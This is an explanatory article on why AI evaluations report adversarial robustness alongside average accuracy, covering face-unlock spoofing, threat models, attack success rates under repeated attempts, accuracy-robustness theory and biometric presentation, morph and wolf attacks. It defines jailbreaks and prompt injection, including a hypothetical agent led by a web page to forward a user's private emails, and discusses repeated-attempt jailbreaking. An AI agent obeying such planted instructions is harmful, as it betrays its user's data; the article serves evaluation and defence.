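# Reporting adversarial robustness alongside average accuracy in AI evaluations

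## What average accuracy and adversarial robustness measure

Average accuracy is the share of ordinary test cases, ones no attacker has chosen, that an AI system handles correctly. Adversarial robustness is how well the system works when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. The two can differ widely in the same product, such as the face lock on a phone.

Under Android's compatibility rules as of July 2024, a face lock may accept a randomly chosen stranger at most once in 50,000 tries. This is a requirement for phone makers, not a rate measured on a particular phone. Printed photographs of the owner, however, unlocked 133 of the 208 phones (64%) that the British consumer organisation Which? has tested since October 2022, according to Speight in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*. The yearly share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. These figures count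 phone models, so they do not give the chance that any single attempt works.

The limit on how often a lock may accept a stranger does not separate good locks from bad ones, because it is one in 50,000 for both Class 1, the weakest of Android's three classes, and Class 3, the strictest. Fairphone, whose current model failed the photo test, told Which? that its lock belongs to Class 1. Google's recent Pixel phones also work from a flat camera image, but Speight lists them as an exception, and they meet the Class 3 standard. *Better Biometrics in Android P* (Mohan, 2018), a post for Google's Android developers, explains that this kind of number describes how a lock treats random inputs and does not account for an active attacker.

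### Describing an attack

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. The thief with the photograph wants to unlock the phone, knows nothing about the matching software, can change only what the camera sees, and spends the price of a print. Without a threat model, it is hard to say whether a system has failed. Honor and Motorola told Which? that they offer face unlock mainly for convenience, which in effect leaves this thief out of their threat model. Which? answers that a feature on offer should be fit for purpose, and Speight points out that an open home screen gives a thief the owner's messages and e-mail, which the thief can use to reset other passwords.

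The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2). Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Some attackers interfere with training, for instance by adding bad examples to the data. Adversarial robustness in the sense above concerns attackers who choose the inputs to a trained system. They may want to make the service unavailable, force it to produce wrong outputs or extract private information. For systems that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds another goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

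Attackers' knowledge of a system ranges from white-box, where they know everything about it, including its internal parameters, to black-box, where they have little more than a normal user's access. Vassilev and colleagues call the black-box case more practical, but say white-box attacks are useful for testing a system against the worst adversary it could face. For image systems, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which need a particular wrong answer. The thief's attack is targeted because the phone must identify the print as its owner's.

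The usual summary of an attack test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that the attacker reaches. Suppose a tester writes 100 requests that a chatbot ought to refuse, tries one disguise on each, and gets a harmful answer to eight. The ASR is 8%. If the tester then retries each request with new wording, up to fifty times, and counts a success if any try works, the ASR cannot fall and will probably rise, perhaps a great deal, although the chatbot is the same. The number of tries allowed per goal is the attempt budget, often written *k*. An ASR means little unless the tester reports this budget, the types of attack used, and who or what judged the answers. NIST's glossary has no entry for attack success rate or threat model, and the taxonomy does not sort attacks by budget, though it mentions a cap on each user's queries as a possible defence.

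A jailbreak is user input meant to make a language model produce output that its safeguards should prevent. Prompt injection plants instructions in content that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for instructions that a user types directly. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in an indirect injection, which a third party carries out. Injection is possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in a retrieved document can act as a command.

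### Three meanings of robustness

The word "robustness" does not always refer to attacks. Gupta and Passerone list three problems under it. The first is distribution shift, in which inputs differ from the training data without malicious intent. This is routine in medical imaging because hospitals differ in their patients, imaging protocols and equipment. The second is noise and distortion, such as a sensor malfunction or a blurred picture. The third is deliberate attack, such as a printed sticker that makes a vision system misread the object it is on. Only deliberate attack bears on adversarial robustness. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) makes a similar distinction and uses "natural robustness" for performance under image changes that arise without an adversary.

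Experiments show that a model can have one of these properties without another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared image classifiers on shifts that arise in real data and on artificial alterations of existing test images. Techniques that helped against the artificial alterations gave little or no consistent benefit on the real shifts. Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial attacks in testing. According to the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a neural network's robustness to random noise can be orders of magnitude higher than its robustness to the smallest change found by deliberate search. A classifier may therefore correctly label images with heavy random noise and still fail on an alteration too faint for a person to notice.

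If an attacker may choose any alteration within a defined set, a network's robustness to that attacker is a lower bound on its robustness to everything else in the set, including random noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* makes this point, with the proviso that the test is done properly. A change of hospital or season usually falls outside any such set, so the bound doesn't apply to it. The review also reports the view that adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered to cause an error) follow naturally from a network's limited tolerance of random noise, and that researchers should work on that tolerance. This view may be right about the cause, but a noise test still can't replace an attack test, because the two results can differ widely.

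An input is adversarial when someone picked it because the model fails on it. It doesn't have to look strange, and Vassilev and colleagues note that it may come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Capability and safety

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, and a safety evaluation measures whether it avoids harm. Both can be run under ordinary conditions or under attack, but their scores mean different things.

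| | Ordinary test cases | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Share of questions or tasks the system gets right | Share it still gets right after someone has tampered with the input |
| Safety evaluation | Share of plainly worded harmful requests it refuses, and share of harmless requests it answers | Share of harmful goals an attacker reaches, for example by jailbreak |

In the safety row, a request for help with a crime counts as "ordinary" if nobody has worked on its wording to get it past the safeguards. The same cell includes harmless requests because a model that refuses everything would otherwise score perfectly. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. A high figure is good in the left-hand cell of this row, but a high attack success rate, in the right-hand cell, is bad.

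The two kinds of evaluation depend on each other. Jailbreaking a model that knows little gains an attacker little, so the same attack success rate becomes more serious as capability grows. Developers use further training to curb harmful outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers as then trying to recover the underlying capability. Prompt injection can cause both capability and safety failures at once. For example, an agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) may read a web page containing malicious instructions, abandon the user's task, which is a capability failure, and forward private emails to the attacker, which is a safety failure.

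### What a single score leaves out

Average accuracy can mislead even when no one is attacking the system. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argue in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a 2023 policy article in *Science*, that aggregate scores hide where a system's errors fall. Their main example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% overall accuracy but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time.

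The score also depends on which faces the tester includes. They write that the program's accuracy would soar if it were retested on light-skinned faces alone, even though its ability had not changed. A rough calculation from the two error rates they quote gives about 96% accuracy for a test set with nine lighter-skinned men for every darker-skinned woman, about 82% for equal numbers of the two, and 65.5% for darker-skinned women alone.

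Averages across tasks have a similar defect. BIG-bench, a benchmark for language models, includes over 200 tasks, and a simple average over them gives sports understanding as much weight as causal reasoning. Overall scores can also mislead when a system is compared with people. Burnell and colleagues cite a breast-cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found.

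The article recommends breaking results down by the features that might affect performance, building benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and publishing the result for every test case so that others can run their own analyses. It cites an analysis that found full results in only 4% of papers at leading AI venues, though that analysis dates from 2018. The article acknowledges that labelling each case takes work and that cutting a data set into small slices can turn up patterns that are only chance. It suggests using large and varied test sets, choosing features in advance where possible, and applying statistical corrections for multiple comparisons.

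Breaking down the results this way would have revealed the gender classifier's weakness, but it might not have revealed the phone's. A breakdown can only show weaknesses related to features that evaluators thought to label, in cases they thought to include. For example, if every face in the test belonged to a live person, analysing the results by age, sex or skin colour would not show how the phone's lock responds to a printed photo.

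### What an attacker adds

An attacker can be thought of as someone who chooses the mix of test cases to produce failures. Even on its worst group, the gender classifier was correct about two-thirds of the time, but an attacker can go further than choosing a group by searching within it for the individual inputs that fail, or by making new ones.

Rare errors matter more when an adversary chooses the inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who runs a million random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so in practice random testing cannot distinguish this system from one that never fails. An adversary may find the failure by searching for it, and can often use it again. A thief with the owner's photograph, for example, presents it to the camera on every try, not once in 50,000 tries by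 chance. Android's test instructions similarly have testers find the angle at which a fake face works most reliably before they start counting results.

How hard an evaluation needs to search for adversarial inputs depends on its purpose. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* contrasts a spam filter whose attackers cannot see inside it with a self-driving car's vision system. The filter's test needs to show whether a realistic spammer can get through. The car's test may instead use an adversary to find the worst case. If a powerful adversary cannot make the system misbehave, that is strong evidence that no accident will either.

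Measured robustness depends on how powerful the attack is. An ordinary accuracy score is an estimate, and more test cases of the same kind make it more precise. An attack result is closer to a lower bound, because it shows what one tester achieved with one set of methods and one budget, and a better attacker may do more. When an attack fails, either the system is robust or the tester was not good enough, and the result alone is not enough to tell which. Vassilev and colleagues report that new defences often look very strong but soon fail against a type of attack their designers had not foreseen. They want people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

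Vassilev and colleagues want accuracy and robustness measured together. Systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack, while those optimised for robustness may lose accuracy on ordinary cases. They argue that a new defence is not clearly an improvement if it raises one and lowers the other.

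## How a high average can hide an exploitable weakness

An evaluation score may average over inputs, types of attack and repeated attempts, but attackers can often choose among them.

### Averaging over inputs

Write f for a classifier, x for an ordinary input and y for its correct label. Average accuracy is

Pr[f(x) = y].

Now let an attacker replace x with any input x′ within a distance ε of it, where ε is small enough that the correct label stays the same. Robust accuracy is

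Pr[f(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x].

If the model gives a wrong answer on any input the attacker can reach from x, then x counts as a failure, even if the model gets all the others right. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula and calls the quantity "astuteness".

Robust accuracy depends on where the errors lie as well as on how many there are. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, so its average accuracy is 99.9%, and an attacker can change any input by up to ε. If the errors are clustered so that only another 0.1% of inputs lie within ε of one, robust accuracy is 99.8%. If every input lies within ε of an error, robust accuracy is zero.

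The second outcome becomes more likely as inputs gain dimensions, which are the numbers needed to describe one input. A small colour picture in the CIFAR-10 data set has 3,072. On a high-dimensional sphere, most points lie close to any region that covers half of it, and the share of points farther away than ε shrinks exponentially as ε grows. This property is called concentration of measure, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives its general definition.

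In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then searched for errors by moving each point only along its own sphere, so that its correct label could not change. The nearest errors they found were on average 0.18 away from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

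They also proved that, for any model on this task, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Here p is the accuracy, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. Errors are farthest away on average when they form a cap around one pole, but even a small cap is close to nearly all points on the sphere. For example, suppose the errors form a cap covering 0.1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions. A random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of about 0.045, and the cap begins 3.09 standard deviations up, at a height of 0.138. An attacker who can move points by 0.2 can push any point higher than about −0.06 into the cap, and 92% of the sphere is above that height. Average accuracy on the sphere is therefore 99.9%,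 while robust accuracy is at most about 8%.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies similar geometry to photographs. If a linear classifier misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies of an image, and the noise has standard deviation σ in each dimension, the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(μ) away from the original image. With a 1% error rate and σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away. Neural networks are not linear, but for most of the test images, the nearest error found was close to the predicted distance. In one example, a network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. A typical noisy copy was 31.4 away from the original, but a search found an image only 0.189 away that the network also classified as a poodle.

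Real images do not fill their space as evenly as points on a sphere, so the limit for spheres does not carry over directly. For MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that covered 1% of the data and was, on average, a distance of 6.59 from an image. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3, so the error rate alone did not force the errors to be that close.

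This weakness may arise partly because training usually minimises average loss. In another experiment with the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues started a simpler network with settings that produced no errors, then trained it further. Its average loss kept falling, but within 1,000 steps the search could find errors.

### Averaging over attack types

Testers usually try several types of attack. Let R(S) be the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause an error using changes from a set S. For m types of attack, Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, distinguish

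average error = [R(S₁) + … + R(Sₘ)] / m

from

worst-case error = R(S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₘ),

where the attacker may use whichever type works on each input. They consider the worst case the more natural measure for security. The average describes an attacker who picks a type at random, as *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) points out.

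Suppose nine types of attack on a system each succeed 1% of the time and a tenth succeeds 61% of the time. The average success rate is 7%, the same as for a second system on which all ten types succeed 7% of the time. An attacker who knows the best type succeeds at least 61% of the time against the first system, but may succeed only 7% of the time against the second.

Even the highest single rate can understate the worst-case error. If the ten attack types with 7% success all work on the same inputs, the worst-case error is 7%, but it rises to 70% if no two work on the same input. The average and the ten individual rates are the same in both cases, so a tester needs to know which attacks succeeded on which inputs to find the worst-case error.

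Attackers can also combine types of change. Tramèr and Boneh studied an attacker who mixes weakened versions of two changes. For linear classifiers, mixing two kinds of bounded pixel noise is no more effective than choosing the better kind for each input. But mixing pixel noise with small rotations and shifts is strictly stronger in the simple setting they analyse. A system can therefore withstand every type of change on a tester's list and still fail against a mixture of them.

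### Averaging over attempts

If an attacker makes k independent attempts at one goal, each with probability p of success, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to each goal separately, then averages the results to get the ASR at a budget of k. The order matters because goals differ in difficulty. The table gives calculated ASRs for four imaginary systems, each with an average ASR of 2% on a single attempt.

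| Chance of success per attempt | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every goal | 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 4% across goals | 2% | 18% | 76% | 97.5% |
| 4% on half the goals, 0 on the rest | 2% | 17% | 49% | 50% |
| 100% on 2% of goals, 0 on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

With a single-attempt average of 2%, an attacker who has 100 attempts per goal may achieve anywhere from 2% to 87% of the goals. The figure is highest when all goals are equally difficult, because each further rise in p adds less to the chance of at least one success. Putting the average p into the formula overstates the ASR whenever goals differ in difficulty. The difference may not show with a small budget, because at ten attempts three of the four systems are still within about a percentage point of one another.

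Schaeffer and colleagues examined attempts to jailbreak several language models with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k. For most models, the average failure rate over all prompts fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b. They proved that this happens when enough prompts have a per-attempt success probability p close to zero, with a density there proportional to p^(b−1). The even spread in the table is the case b = 1, in which ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many failures, 2.5% instead of 24%. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law because every prompt succeeded within the budget, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the average down.

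Some attackers don't care which goal they reach. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes repeated attempts at one goal from attempts that each take a new goal at random. In the second case, every attempt has the average chance of success, and all four systems in the table have an 87% chance of at least one breach in 100 attempts. A threat model therefore needs to state whether the attacker wants a particular goal or any success at all.

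These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts, while one who resends identical text to a model that always gives the same answer gains nothing. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on banking tasks, states the same condition for its own figures on repeated trials. It also counts how many of its 25 tasks each model completed in none, some or all of eight attempts. Two models in the same setting each completed 20 tasks at least once, but one completed eight of them every time and the other only one. The same count for attack goals would show whether a low ASR comes from a few goals that attackers always achieve or many that they achieve occasionally.

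### What zero successes can establish

Testers sometimes report that no attack succeeded. If each of n independent trials has probability p of success, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. If p were higher, the testers would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on p. With no successes, the limit is about 3% after 100 trials and about 0.1% after 3,000.

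Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not appear in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. Other confidence levels are possible, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* notes for small early trials. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

Even after 100 failures, an upper limit of 3% on p gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If p is 3%, another 100 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Testing 100 different goals once each limits only the average success rate for a single attempt, so it doesn't show how many goals could be achieved with more attempts.

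The limit also covers only the kind of attack the tester sampled. If a hundred attempts with one disguise fail, that sets no limit on how often a different disguise would succeed. Likewise, if a model makes no errors on ten million random points from each of the two spheres, the upper limit on its error rate is about three in ten million, but only for points drawn at random.

When a study finds no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for harm. When an attack test finds no successful attacks, this includes asking whether the judge would have recognised one.

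### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Theorists disagree about whether the data make the loss of average accuracy under robust training unavoidable or whether better training could prevent it.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict. Each input has a class y, either +1 or −1. One feature of the input equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only the average of the weak features is right more than 99% of the time.

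An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 in this example, can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features look as if they came from the other class. The classifier that relies on them is then right less than 1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature keeps its 95% accuracy, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

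Every classifier faces this conflict. To be right more than 95% of the time, it has to go against the reliable feature in some of the 5% of cases where that feature is wrong, and it can only use the weak features to do so. The attacker can make the other 95% of cases look exactly like these misleading ones, even though their correct labels are the opposite. A classifier with 99% average accuracy gets at least four-fifths of the unattacked misleading cases right, so it gets at least four-fifths of the attacked lookalikes wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if p is the reliability of the strong feature (0.95 here) and average accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p).

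The proof covers every classifier, even one trained on unlimited data. It assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong, that many weak features carry the remaining information, and that the attacker can change each weak feature by at least 2η. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore claims only that the result holds for some data distributions. This doesn't establish that it holds for photographs or chatbot prompts.

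Tramèr and Boneh used almost the same task to show that two forms of robustness can conflict. An attacker who can make a large change to one feature can reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that withstands this attacker needs the weak features. An attacker who makes tiny changes to every feature can reverse all the weak ones. Every classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. They caution that distributions this simple do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

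Yang and colleagues replied that standard image data do not meet the conditions for an unavoidable conflict. Their proof assumes that the classes are separated, meaning that examples from different classes are always at least 2r apart. If an attacker moves an input by less than r, the input stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so a classifier that picks the nearest class still labels it correctly. Such a classifier has both perfect average accuracy and perfect robust accuracy. The proof does not apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in that task overlap.

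They then measured how far apart the classes were in four image data sets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.110 for SVHN, a set of house numbers, and 0.220 for CIFAR-10. Attack tests on both data sets usually allow each pixel value to change by at most about 0.031. The distances were larger for MNIST and a subset of ImageNet, although they had to set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images.

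The proof assumes that the classes are separated everywhere, including in images nobody has collected, and that the classifier has exact information about where each class lies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite sample cannot establish the first assumption. Distances between samples can be misleading because random points in high dimensions are usually far apart. By a rough calculation, if someone drew 10,000 random points on each of the two spheres described earlier, the closest pair from different spheres would be about 1.4 apart, although the spheres are only 0.3 apart. This weakens the evidence for the argument but does not refute it, because images are not random points on spheres.

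Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, training may not find it. Every robust training method that Yang and colleagues tried lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they attribute this to the methods. Tsipras and colleagues had already written that, even where such a classifier exists, current models may get their accuracy from fragile features and lose some of it when robust training makes those features unusable.

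More recent theory also allows classes to overlap. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the best classifier for ordinary inputs with the best classifier against an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε. They prove that the boundary between the two classes shifts by at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the original boundary is smooth enough. The proof requires continuous data densities, a clear change in the more likely class at the boundary, and no restriction on the choice of classifier. They follow Nakkiran, who blamed the conflict between robustness and accuracy on classifiers that are too simple.

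Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras and colleagues' theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers. The two proofs are still compatible, because the strong feature in the earlier task takes only the values +1 and −1 and so has no continuous density. The new theorem also concerns the position of the decision boundary, not robust accuracy. If many cases lie within ε of the boundary, even the best classifier will fail on a large share of them under attack.

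The finite-data version of the theorem requires on the order of (1/ε)^(Cd) samples, where d is the number of dimensions and C is between 1.5 and 3. With C = 2, ε = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, that is about 10²⁰ samples. Existing image data sets have thousands of dimensions and far fewer samples, so the theorem gives no guarantee for networks trained on them.

The choice of training examples can also create a conflict between average and robust accuracy. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simplified problem with two equally common classes, in which the model trains on attacked inputs. In this problem, adding hard examples to the training set raises the model's average accuracy on hard test cases but lowers its robust accuracy on them. A developer who tracked only average accuracy would therefore keep adding hard examples while the model became easier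 to attack.

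## Spoofing experiments on accurate biometric systems

A biometric system compares a new sample, such as a face or a fingerprint, with a stored template and accepts the sample if their similarity score reaches a threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is how often it accepts a stranger who makes no effort to imitate the target, and the false non-match rate is how often it rejects the genuine user. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but increases the false non-match rate.

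In a presentation attack, also called spoofing, an attacker shows the sensor a fake or altered trait, such as a printed photograph or a moulded finger. The false match rate (FMR) does not measure this risk, because it depends only on how strangers' own traits score. If a fake scores about as high as the real trait, no threshold can reject the fake and still accept the owner, even if the FMR is low.

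### Fake fingers and photographs

In *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002) tested 11 fingerprint devices with optical or capacitive sensors. They cast gelatine fingers in moulds made from live fingers or from prints left on glass. All 11 devices accepted the fakes, at rates the researchers described as "extremely high". The two kinds of mould correspond to different threat models, because an attacker normally needs the owner's help to mould a live finger but can use a print left on glass without it.

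Patents already described ways to check that a finger was alive, but suppliers usually did not say whether their products used them. Suppliers also rarely disclosed tests with artificial fingers, so buyers could not easily tell how a device would respond to one. In slides for a talk that May, Matsumoto (2002) argued that assessors should test these systems for security against fraud as well as for accuracy.

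*Deeply Vulnerable* (Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel, 2017) used five face recognisers to examine whether more accurate systems do any better against fakes, which the gelatine experiment does not show. FaceNet, LightCNN and VGG-Face are deep neural networks, ISV is an older statistical method that uses hand-designed features, and ROC-SDK is a commercial product. The fakes were printed photographs of the target, and photographs or videos of the target on a screen. They came from three public data sets, whose evaluation parts contain 3,220 attack samples of 47 people.

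The researchers set each recogniser's threshold to give an FMR of 0.1% on a separate group of people, then measured its error rates on the evaluation group. The table combines their results for the three data sets and shows the share of genuine users accepted instead of the false non-match rate.

| Recogniser | Strangers accepted (FMR) | Genuine users accepted | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
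| FaceNet | 0.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| LightCNN | 0.5% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| VGG-Face | 0.0% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| ROC-SDK | 0.1% | 93.3% | 84.5% |
| ISV | 0.5% | 55.0% | 36.1% |

At this threshold, the more accurate a recogniser was, the more fakes it accepted. ISV looks the most resistant, but it also rejected 45% of genuine users, which would make it useless in practice.

The link between accuracy and vulnerability is less consistent at the other threshold they tried, where, in the separate group, a system accepts strangers about as often as it rejects genuine users. (The error rate at such a threshold is called the equal error rate, or EER.) ISV was less accurate than ROC-SDK there (its two error rates averaged 7.3%, against 4.9%) but accepted more fakes (94.4% against 87.8%). LightCNN and VGG-Face had the same average error, 1.2%, but accepted 99.8% and 97.0% of the fakes, respectively. Mohammadi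 and colleagues conclude that more accurate methods are also more vulnerable, but their results support this only as a tendency among five systems.

The likely reason is that an accurate recogniser has to accept its owner in poor light, at an odd angle or through a cheap camera, so its developers train it to disregard such differences. A good photograph differs from a live face in much the same ways, for example in colour, sharpness and glare, so the recogniser also disregards the signs of a fake. The developers of the three networks had not trained them to tell live faces from pictures of faces.

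The figures fit this explanation, since the recognisers that accepted genuine users most reliably also accepted fakes most reliably. The explanation may also account for the exception. At the equal-error threshold, ISV and ROC-SDK accepted almost the same share of genuine users (95.3% and 95.2%), and ISV was less accurate only because it accepted more strangers. ROC-SDK may also have accepted a smaller share of fakes because it failed to process some of the images. Mohammadi and colleagues suspect that a filter for poor-quality pictures caused this, but they could not check because the product's design is secret.

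Their confidence intervals extend less than two percentage points either way, which is probably too narrow for samples that show only 47 people. The experiment also tested recognisers alone, whereas a finished product may add a separate detector for fakes. The acceptance rate for fakes can also rise without any change to the recogniser, because the fakes can improve. High-quality screen attacks generally worked better in the newest data set, from 2016, than in the two older ones, and Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the newest set also used better screens.

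The threshold helps more when fakes resemble the target less closely. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) measured how often a face recogniser accepted people made up to look like someone else. It accepted 17.1% of them at a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, 6.3% at an FMR of 0.1% and 2.1% at 0.01%, while still rejecting fewer than 0.1% of genuine users. At an FMR of 0.001% it accepted none, but rejected 6.3% of genuine users. The average score was 0.945 for genuine users, 0.168 for made-up impostors and 0.057 for ordinary strangers, so a threshold could separate most impostors from genuine users. Even so, at an FMR of 0.1% a made-up impostor was about 63 times as likely to be accepted as a stranger who did not try to look like the target.

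### Morphed passport photographs

A morph is a picture that blends two people's faces so that a recogniser may match it to both. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Scherhag and colleagues tested morphs on VeriFace, a commercial product, and OpenFace, an open-source neural network. Both recognisers were highly susceptible to the attack.

With passports, the fake can be the stored reference image. If an office prints a morph of two people's faces in a passport, both people may be able to travel on it. Each of them shows the border camera a real, live face, so a detector that looks for masks and printed photographs finds nothing. An ordinary false match rate (FMR) test would also miss the problem, because each of its reference pictures shows only one person.

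Mohammadi and colleagues expected morphing to apply in very few situations. This is reasonable for phones, whose owners enrol their own faces in front of the camera, but less reassuring for an authority that accepts photographs from applicants.

### Attacks that need no copy of the target

An attacker who has never seen the target's finger or face can still do better than a random stranger by looking for an input that matches many people. Biometrics researchers call such an input a wolf. Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, proposed a measure for this threat and compared it with the false accept rate (FAR), a close relative of the FMR. Write s for an input and t for a stored template. Then

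FAR = average over human samples s of [average over t of Pr(s matches t)]

and the wolf attack probability is

WAP = maximum over all possible inputs s of [average over t of Pr(s matches t)].

The WAP cannot be lower than the FAR, because it is a maximum where the FAR is an average, and the attacker may also use artificial inputs that no human body would produce. This threat model assumes that the attacker fully knows the matching algorithm but has no information about the victim's trait. The WAP is therefore an upper limit on the probability that a single attempt succeeds without a copy of the trait, and an attacker with a good copy may succeed more often.

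Une and colleagues also proved that an attacker needs at least 1/WAP different wolves to cover every user. If the best wolf matches 0.1% of templates, the attacker needs at least 1,000 wolves.

They calculated the WAP for a simple fingerprint algorithm that compares minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. In their example, a template has 40 minutiae spread over 400 possible positions, and each minutia points in one of four directions. The algorithm accepts a print if at least 25 minutiae agree in both position and direction. A random forgery with 40 minutiae succeeds with a probability of about 2⁻¹¹¹, which is effectively never. If the forgery instead has a minutia in all 400 positions, every position in the template matches and only the directions are left to chance, so the probability rises to about 2⁻²¹, or one in two million. If the algorithm required only ten matching minutiae,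 the same forgery would succeed more than half the time.

Ratha and colleagues had analysed this algorithm earlier and pointed out that a system could easily recognise and reject a print with far too many minutiae. Une and colleagues reply that an evaluation should first establish how strong the matching algorithm is without extra checks. The two positions are compatible as long as someone confirms that the finished product does reject such prints.

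A second algorithm, which matches finger veins, has a WAP of 100%. It labels each part of an image as vein, background or ambiguous, and it counts a mismatch only where one image has vein and the other has background. An image that is ambiguous everywhere therefore has no mismatches and matches every template at every threshold. Une and colleagues stress that they found this universal wolf only for the matching step. A real attacker would also have to get the image through the camera and the software that extracts the veins.

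In *Security evaluation of a finger vein authentication algorithm against wolf attack*, Otsuka, Ohki and colleagues later tried this on an experimental system they built to the published design. They compared 280 images of 70 human fingers with a single image of an artificial finger. At a threshold that gave an EER of 1.6%, the artificial finger matched 51.6% of the human images. The theoretical rate was 100%, but noise and uneven light had turned some of the ambiguous areas into vein or background. The researchers tested only one artificial finger, and a better one might match more images.

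Fingerprint sensors on phones have a related weakness. Roy, Memon and Ross explain in *MasterPrint* that these sensors are small, so each image shows only part of a finger, and phones often store several partial prints of one finger to compensate. A partial print holds less information than a whole one, and every stored print gives an impostor another chance to match. If each comparison has an FMR of 0.1% and the comparisons are independent, a random stranger has about a 1.2% chance of matching at least one of 12 stored partial prints.

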